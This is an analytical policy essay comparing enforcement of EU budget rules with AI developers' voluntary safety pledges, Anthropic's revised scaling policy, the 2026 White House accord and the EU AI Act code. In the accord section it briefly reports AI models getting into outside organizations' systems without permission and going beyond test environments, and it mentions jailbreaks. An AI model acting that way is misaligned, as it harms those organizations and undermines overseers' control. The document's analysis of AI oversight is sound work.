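The enforcers also have different interests. The Environment Agency loses nothing when a brewery pays £30,000. By contrast, a finance minister who fines Spain €2 billion antagonizes its government and may unsettle the bond markets that the minister's own country relies on. An automatic rule would be harder to keep in force against a large state than against a brewery, because the states write the rules. Automatic penalties still have a clear advantage. Even if a target is soft, firms that miss it have to pay, and anyone can see how soft it is when the results are published.

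### Can an unused fine restrain a deficit?

Defenders of the EU rules reply that the threat of a fine can restrain governments even if none ever pays one, as a speed camera can slow drivers who never get a ticket. They argue that counting fines is the wrong way to judge the rules, because the procedure also embarrasses governments, worries lenders and helps finance ministers resist colleagues who want more money.

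Portugal and Spain provide some evidence that the EU's budget rules helped reduce deficits. Portugal's deficit was down to about 2 per cent of GDP in 2016, the year the EU cancelled its fine, and Spain's was below 3 per cent by 2018. In 2011 the EU had deficit procedures open against 24 of its 27 members, and by mid-2019 it had closed them all. But economies were recovering and interest rates were very low, so most deficits would have shrunk anyway.

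In *Bunching at 3 Percent* (2018), a study for the International Monetary Fund, Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender estimated how deficits would have been distributed without the limit. They found that the limit made large deficits rarer and left more countries close to 3 per cent. Surpluses were rarer too, as if some governments treated the limit as a target. In *National numerical fiscal rules* (2015), Wolf Heinrich Reuter found that governments complied with national budget rules only about half the time, but their budgets still moved towards the limits.

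So the rules probably restrain deficits somewhat, but it is much less clear that the fines are the reason, since lenders and voters can also react to a broken limit. Some of the restraint also came only from accounting. Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff showed in 2006 that governments had used accounting devices to keep reported deficits down while their debts kept growing. The effect also seems weakest where a fine is least likely. France, which Juncker excused by name, has run a deficit above 3 per cent of GDP in most years since 2002.

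## AI developers' safety pledges, 2023 to early 2026

When AI developers began making safety promises in 2023, nobody could fine them for breaking one, whereas EU finance ministers can fine a government for its deficit, though they never have. Most of the promises also had no deadlines, and each company judged for itself whether it had kept them.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models by attacking them (*red-teaming*), to share information about risks, and to protect their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated sound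 and images, and publish what their models can and can't do. The last two commitments were to research risks to society and to use AI on problems such as climate change.

Unlike the 2026 accord, the commitments had no deadlines, so a company that had done nothing could always say it was still working on them. The companies were to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect, but nobody was assigned to check that they did. The White House vaguely threatened legislation, saying it would remind the companies of their responsibilities and take "decisive action to keep Americans safe".

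Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For the commitment on model weights, for example, they asked whether the company keeps its weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments, so the companies may well have read them differently too.

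The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores.

Some of these marks were easy to get. Four questions were about labelling sound and images, and companies whose models don't produce either got full marks on them. Without those questions, the average drops to about 47 per cent. Every company also got a mark for reporting what its models can do, which it would presumably have done anyway to sell them.

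The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score for this commitment as 17 per cent in their abstract and 23 per cent in their results. The figures differ because they list Palantir among the companies that scored zero in their introduction, but give it full marks in the detailed scores. Whichever score is correct, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing to show that they did any of the three things.

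The researchers scored silence as failure, so a company that failed may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences to thieves. Some of the companies develop few models of their own, so the commitment to protect weights hardly applied to them. Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Meta got a mark for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

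The scores also can't show what the pledge changed. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight about 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. The study provides better evidence that violations were hard to detect. Wang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of documents and still couldn't tell whether most of the companies protected their model weights, so a company that broke this promise ran little risk of detection.

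### One deadline: a safety framework by February 2025

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. This pledge did have a deadline, with each company due to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes the pledge's main terms. Each company had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached them. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds.

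METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of the frameworks. The table compares the early 2025 and December 2025 versions of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| What the company had published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework by early 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| A draft by early 2025, a final version later | xAI |
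| Nothing on the early list, a framework later | Nvidia |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Ten companies probably met the deadline, and xAI met it only with a draft. Nvidia was missing from METR's early list but can't have been very late, because METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with published policies in March. IBM had summarized its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither.

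The deadline seems to have had some effect. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks, and by March 2025 there were twelve. A framework takes little effort to write, and attending the summit without one would have been awkward. But METR still counted twelve in December 2025, as none of the other eight companies had published a framework in the nine months since March.

Those eight appear to have lost almost nothing. The commitments included no penalty and no body to impose one, and the host governments had no legal power to punish a company for breaking them. The companies did have to accept appearing on METR's list and in research papers. Zhang and colleagues, for example, point out that none of the three Chinese signatories published. Seventeen Chinese companies also signed a domestic safety pledge in December 2024, but a survey by the social enterprise Concordia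 AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published any results from their risk evaluations.

Publishing a framework was a procedural milestone, and a company could meet it with a document that contained little detail. According to METR, nine of the twelve frameworks in December 2025 had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a model's release, and eight had conditions for halting its development. The Seoul promise requires all three, and only Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three. By this stricter count, six of the 20 signatories had written down what they promised in Seoul.

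### Milestones tied to capability

Most milestones in water, climate and budget agreements have a date, but a safety framework ties an AI company's duties to what its models can do. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, and sets out the safeguards that a model with this capability would need. It tests its models at intervals. If one of them has the capability, the company must put the safeguards in place before going further, or stop if it can't.

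OpenAI, for example, has two thresholds for each type of danger. It won't release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Tying safeguards to a capability instead of a date makes sense when nobody knows how soon a danger will arrive. A fixed date might be years too early or too late, and it could make a company pay for safeguards against a capability that never appears. In the lake example, a firm could promise to install a filter once the algae reached a certain density, instead of by the end of year four. But if the firm also took the samples, it could take them in the cleanest corner of the lake or wait until the summer was over.

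A model that reaches a threshold is usually the best one the company has built so far, so delaying it to comply is also expensive. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, that Anthropic saw this problem in its own policy. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold if doing so meant very costly safeguards or even a pause.

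Even an honest company may not know whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic (2026) says its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish. The EU's tests of car emissions were misleading, but they produced a number that everyone could compare with the limit.

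Capability milestones have worked at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the threshold for helping with weapons. It therefore applied the stricter safeguards it had promised, called ASL-3, though nobody outside the company forced it to. These safeguards include software that screens users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content.

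Earlier that month, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to have to meet. According to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that a few employees who might steal a model add little danger compared with many users who get around its safeguards. This may be correct, but a deadline puts less pressure on a company that can lower the standard shortly beforehand.

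### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic couldn't keep up with the safety procedures those models required.

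Anthropic's promise always had an exception. At first it applied only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version of the policy, in October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out that this exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was binding.

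Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, has no general promise to pause. Anthropic now promises to delay a *highly capable* model, roughly one that could do or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers, in two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a good case that it is containing the risk, and Anthropic doesn't yet match their safeguards.

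In a close race with even one careless competitor, neither situation applies.

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. But it turned its commitment to security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it calls "not hard commitments". By July 2026, Anthropic had added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, which still leaves the decision to the company.

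Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while the others continue, it says, the least careful set the pace and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic also says that governments have moved slowly and that it might not be able to meet some of the higher requirements alone. It cites the research organization RAND, which considers protection against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher requirements so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company was blunter, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

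The argument has some force, since the lake would be worse off if a firm on it shut down and its customers moved to a dirtier one. But it assumes that Anthropic is safer than whichever company would take its place, and every developer can say that about itself. Anthropic also says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it could have kept the promise until a competitor forced the choice.

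Critics objected to the change and to how Anthropic had previously described the promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". One reader replied that employees had told him exactly that more than a dozen times and had urged him to hold the company to it. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now see no value in any AI company's safety commitments. METR's policy director, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which the risk rises gradually and no clear threshold forces anyone to stop.

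Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. Releasing one without adequate safeguards would once have visibly broken a promise and risked public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. A pause would also have sent a strong signal to governments. A report that calls the risk too high but justifies the release anyway won't have the same effect. They add that if Anthropic believes the problem is collective, it should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

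They still came to see the new policy more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it's better for a company to be open about this than to leave in place a promise it won't honour. This is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but in making it they also concede that the original promise wasn't credible.

Canada left the Kyoto Protocol before its target period ended, so it never formally missed its target. Anthropic also withdrew its promise before it had to keep or break it. A heavier penalty for breaking the promise wouldn't have prevented this, because a company that can withdraw with little consequence can avoid the penalty.

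Anthropic lost some trust, while companies that never published a framework attracted much less criticism. Reputational damage therefore works badly as a penalty here, because it falls mainly on companies that made a clear promise.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has had an exception like Anthropic's old one. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says it will do this only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

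A promise that depends on what others do can help a group cooperate. In the flood protection example, each town kept building only as long as the other did. A developer that expects OpenAI to match its shortcuts also has less to gain from taking them. But weakening safeguards is a poor way to punish a competitor because it mostly endangers the public, whereas a town that stops building deprives the other town of protection.

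These exceptions also give the least careful developer a lot of influence over everyone else's safeguards, much as the most reluctant firm determines the outcome in Manzini and Mariotti's bargaining model. A company looking for a careless competitor will often find one, because eight of the Seoul signatories have no framework (though not all of them train the most capable models) and other developers never signed.

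Companies will often have to guess how careful their competitors are. Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether its conditions apply. OpenAI's clause keeps the safeguards in place unless the company concludes that a competitor has released something dangerous. Anthropic's new policy requires a delay only if the company has clear evidence of its own lead or strong evidence of its competitors' caution. When the evidence is unclear, OpenAI must therefore keep its safeguards, while Anthropic may continue development. This makes OpenAI's promise stronger on this point, although OpenAI decides for itself whether the exception applies.

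### Companies that enforce their own promises

In the lake example, the town council hesitated to charge firm B because it feared losing jobs and votes. Under a safety framework, the AI company has the roles of both firm B and the council. It writes the promise, runs the tests, decides whether a model has reached a threshold and bears all the losses from a pause. It can also change the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give the public advance notice. It revised the policy four times between February and July 2026.

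Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a test of accountability from political theory. Outsiders must be able to see what an organization does, and some body must be able to make it justify its actions and impose consequences. US Food and Drug Administration regulation of medical devices meets all three conditions because the agency reviews the evidence, questions manufacturers and can order a recall. Rost considers AI companies' voluntary commitments the weakest in institutional design of the six arrangements he compares.

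Anthropic's new policy does better on the first two conditions than on the third. The risk reports give outsiders more information, including about some models that the company uses only internally. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review and has had to approve the reviewers. About once a year, Anthropic also hires an outside party to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe. If a reviewer concludes a model is too dangerous, the company can publish the criticism and release the model anyway. Williams and Freund say that for now Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework".

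Self-enforcement still has some value. Anthropic says its policy made the whole company treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, which led it to develop better screening software. A published rule probably helps safety staff win arguments with colleagues who want to launch sooner, much as EU budget rules are supposed to help finance ministers resist other departments. But Anthropic kept the requirement it could meet at what it calls reasonable cost, and gave up the one that might have stopped it from competing. This fits the argument by Downs and colleagues that parties mostly keep promises that require little of them.

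### Did the pledges lead to laws?

The best argument for the pledges is that other companies, and later legislators, copied them. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own. Twelve companies had such a framework by March 2025. California, New York and the EU have since begun making the practice a legal requirement. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts, notes that most measures for managing AI risks are still voluntary but that a few jurisdictions are starting to make some of them law (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

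Zhang and colleagues also say the frameworks informed these laws, and the similarities are unlikely to be coincidental. California requires large developers to describe how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the central idea of Anthropic's first policy. The pledges probably made legislating easier, since by 2025 legislators could point to a dozen companies that had already written a framework.

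Some of these laws would probably have passed without the pledges. The EU was working on its AI Act before any company had published a framework. Pledges can also delay a law, as in Glachant's model, where a polluter signs an agreement partly to put off legislation. The White House commitments were meant to last until regulation replaced them, and by early 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. Nobody can say whether the pledges delayed Congress, but Anthropic blames a political climate that favours competitiveness and growth, which seems a more likely explanation.

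The pledges led most of the Seoul signatories to publish safety frameworks, which is easy to do, but were much less effective at committing companies to pause development. A company that pauses could lose its place among the leading developers, and the company best known for promising to do so withdrew the promise before it was tested. Zhang and colleagues cite that reversal as a reason to put such requirements into law. A law that makes a company follow its own framework would let a regulator punish a breach, but it wouldn't by itself stop the company from writing a weaker framework first.

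## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence and its first deadlines

Anthropic's chief executive signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a new safety pledge, at the White House in September 2026, seven months after the company dropped its general promise to pause. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Like the 2023 commitments, the accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the companies agreed to some, and the earliest is 31 December.

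### What the companies signed

Trump signed the accord on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The White House's December statement lists Musk's company as SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

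The text fits on one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company is to have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its *alignment*, meaning whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into computer systems.
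2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies had a recent reason to mention hacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that models went beyond their test environments.

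The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The accord says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but that the companies are committed to the steps either way.

### What the accord left open

The accord itself sets no dates, no penalties and no standard for auditors to apply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also lacks a common government-appointed auditor and a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and presumably pays it. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the report.

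In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could ask its auditor to look only at its protection against biological weapons and leave out hacking.

The promises may also require little new work. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical blog post, every leading developer already has safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight of AI. That is probably truer of Anthropic and OpenAI than of Nvidia, whose main business is chips. The accord also allows an "auditor or evaluator", so a company could reasonably read it as asking only for a test of one model before its release, which is less work than checking whether the company's controls work all year round.

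The promise to set standards together carries a legal risk. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that the meetings could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Fear of such suits gives each company a reason to write its own standards, and companies can also use the risk to excuse having none.

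### The dates set in December

In October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. On 3 December its members met representatives of the six companies and set dates for parts of the accord. The table is based on the White House statement as quoted by CNA (2026).

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do | Could an outsider tell that a company had done it? |
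|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company or the auditor discloses the contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | Yes, if the announcement is public |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Only if the company publishes them |
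| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Only if the company reports the meeting |

All five deadlines are procedural milestones. The deadline for minimum standards comes closest to an outcome milestone, but a company can meet it by adopting a document, however low the standards are. An outcome milestone might count how often a company's models get into outside systems without permission. But the public largely depends on the companies to report such incidents, so a company could meet the target by not looking hard for them.

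Announcing a process is an especially easy milestone, because a company meets it by saying how it will introduce controls, which could be months before any control works. The board meeting is easier still, because a company that "will aim to" hold one hasn't clearly broken its word if the meeting doesn't take place. European carmakers had similarly promised only to "make every effort" to reach their 2003 range.

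The companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to check. That order can make sense, because an experienced auditor could help a company write better standards. The announced dates don't include a deadline for completing an audit, so a board committee that meets in late January may have little to review except the company's own account of its progress.

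Even so, the dates improve on the original accord, because from 1 January a company will either have an auditor or be late.

### Embarrassment as a penalty

A company that misses a date mainly risks its reputation. Semafor, quoted by Political Wire, said the December meeting "adds heft" to the accord, and it probably does. There are only six companies, all famous, so a journalist can ask each of them on 1 January who its auditor is. A company that can't answer will look bad if the other five can.

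The Seoul commitments suggest that the risk of public embarrassment can get companies to write documents, but that companies that ignore it face few consequences. This pressure also doesn't apply to companies that never accepted the deadline, such as Microsoft and Amazon, which sell access to powerful models too.

The White House could add to the embarrassment by naming a late company, but it has an interest in the accord looking successful. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Announcing in January that one of them had failed to hire an auditor would undermine that claim.

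### Investors and the Federal Trade Commission

Some officials expect the accord to be enforced through securities law. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, and others in the administration believe outside audits and reports to boards have severe consequences under securities law. If an auditor told the board that a company's controls were failing, and the company told investors that they worked, shareholders could sue. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company already have public shareholders, and Anthropic has filed to sell shares.

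Shareholders can sue without the White House's permission, which makes this threat more credible than most of the others. But it depends on having an audit report to contradict, so it does little against a company that never hires an auditor. It also gives companies that hire one a reason to keep the audit narrow.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The inquiry became public on 30 September, the day after the signing. According to AI Central, it concerns how the companies contain their AI agents and what they disclose about incidents, and it had already been under way for weeks. It therefore can't have been a response to a breach of the accord. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the agency will compel executives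 to testify and hand over documents.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a new law. A company that falsely claimed to have an auditor would be an obvious target. According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the agency has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies for false claims. A company that admits missing a deadline hasn't deceived anyone, so the FTC would have a much weaker case against it. A company that says nothing may be even safer. The FTC can therefore deter companies from lying about compliance, but that doesn't make them comply.

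The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force, so he is well placed to know who missed a deadline. But he doesn't seem eager to defend the companies' safety promises. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking exemptions from antitrust law. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 also told the FTC to review its earlier investigations and make sure they didn't unduly burden AI innovation.

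### The three weeks without Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the government showed that it could hurt a developer badly. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get an export licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic blocked everyone's access to be sure of complying.

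Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the department about jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic said the order was based on a misunderstanding, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The government let about 100 American organizations use Mythos again after two weeks, and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them.

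The government also won OpenAI's cooperation without issuing an order. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners.

A penalty this large could enforce cheap milestones even if companies thought the penalty was very unlikely. Suppose an auditor costs a company $5 million and a three-week suspension of its best model would cost it $500 million. If everyone would notice a missed deadline, the company does better to hire the auditor as long as missing the deadline raises the chance of a suspension by more than one percentage point. The same threat couldn't make the company hold back a new model if doing so would cost $2 billion, even if the suspension were certain.

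But the threat works only if missing a deadline makes the suspension more likely. If a company sees a 5 per cent chance of suspension whether or not it hires an auditor, the threat gives it no reason to hire one. Nothing so far connects export controls to the accord. They exist to limit what foreigners can obtain, and Commerce would probably struggle to justify using them because a company was late in hiring an auditor.

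Anthropic's other dispute with the government makes the connection look weaker. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its technology. A federal judge paused the label, and the litigation was continuing in July. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, who warns that a related power, a government role in choosing who gets early access to models, could be turned against companies in "any sort of conflict with the administration". If companies come to believe that penalties depend on their relations with the White House, they will put more effort into those relations than into their controls.

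### Does the administration want to enforce anything?

Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for new AI regulation. In an executive order he signed in June, he asked developers to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, a period he had cut from 90 days in an earlier draft. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order bars the use of its testing scheme to create a compulsory licence. Kupor told Curi that fixed rules could quickly become obsolete and have unintended consequences.

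The administration is divided, however. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have quietly encouraged some oversight, Curi reports, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael, another of the task force's leaders, are wary of it. The voluntary tests have already covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so companies cooperate with this White House when its requests are manageable.

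The administration has been lax about its own AI deadlines. A December 2025 order against state AI laws gave federal agencies three tasks to finish by 11 March 2026. More than a month after that date, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* found that the agencies hadn't completed or publicly announced any of them. One of the three, an FTC statement on how consumer protection law applies to AI, appeared on 1 July, 16 weeks late and only as a proposal (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). This is fairly weak evidence about the accord, because writing a legal policy that will survive in court is much harder than asking a company for its auditor's name. But it is awkward for officials who missed their own deadlines by months to complain about a company that is a few weeks late.

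The task force may not last long enough to raise objections. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for its work. That period ends around 12 February, less than two weeks after the accord's last deadline. If the task force disbands then, someone else will have to ask what the auditors found.

### A start or a substitute

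The signatories disagree about how much the accord settles. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. Amodei, who had been calling for slower development and for placing outside evaluators inside the companies, told reporters that it was only "a start". The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* quotes Bessent as saying in an interview that "it is the people at the labs who have to accept responsibility."

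Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, dismissed the accord, calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and urging Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called the accord "a recipe for disaster".

The blog AI Central objects instead that the companies would benefit if Congress turned the accord into law, because they already have the required teams and committees while smaller competitors would have to build them. This may be too cynical, since a law could also add penalties and published audits that the accord lacks, and Congress is considering a bill that includes outside evaluation. But if AI Central is right, the prospect of legislation puts little pressure on the six companies. Under a law that only repeated the accord, a company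 that missed the December deadline would still have to hire its auditor, but it would pay no penalty for the delay.

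## European and US state laws behind AI safety commitments

A company that misses a deadline under the White House accord does not break any law. But most of the six signatories offer AI models in the European Union and California, where the law already requires some of what they promised.

### A voluntary code and a legal duty

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can handle many kinds of task. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Article 53 requires every provider to document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Article 55 also requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, keep them secure and report serious incidents.

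The Act doesn't specify which tests a provider must run or how much security is enough. Independent experts worked out these details in a *code of practice*, after consulting AI companies, researchers and campaign groups. Signing is voluntary, and a provider that signs can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act. One that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. By contrast, a company could ignore the Seoul commitments without owing any penalty.

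Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The law firm Jones Day (2025) warned that companies that did not sign would have to do more to show compliance and might attract closer attention from regulators.

The Act also covered the possibility that the experts would fail. Article 56(9) set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. If it could not be finished by 2 August, or if the Commission's AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself. This was a fallback in the strict sense, because it would have settled what each provider had to do without the providers' consent or new legislation.

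The experts missed the first date, which had no consequence attached, and met the second. They published the code on 10 July. On 1 August, a day before it could have used the fallback, the Commission issued an opinion that the code met the requirements of both articles, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The fallback may have helped, but the legal duties also began on 2 August, so everyone had a separate reason to finish.

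The fallback was also a rather weak threat, because the Commission was free not to use it and, if it did, would have had to do in a hurry what had taken the experts most of a year. The industry didn't get everything it wanted from the code either. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, complained of "a disproportionate burden" in the final text, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025).

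### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. Soares (2026) confirms in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta hasn't signed. An online encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, names three large Chinese developers that also haven't signed.

| Position | Companies |
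|---|---|
| Signed in full | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only the chapter on safety and security | xAI |
| Not signed | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, among others |

Meta said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Nvidia, which signed the White House accord, isn't on the Commission's list. xAI will have to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

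Mistral promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework but had not done so by December 2025. However, it has signed the EU code, whose safety chapter requires such a framework from providers of the most advanced models. If Mistral trains one of these models, it will have to give the Commission a framework.

### A year of duties without fines

The duties began on 2 August 2025 for models released from that day on, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

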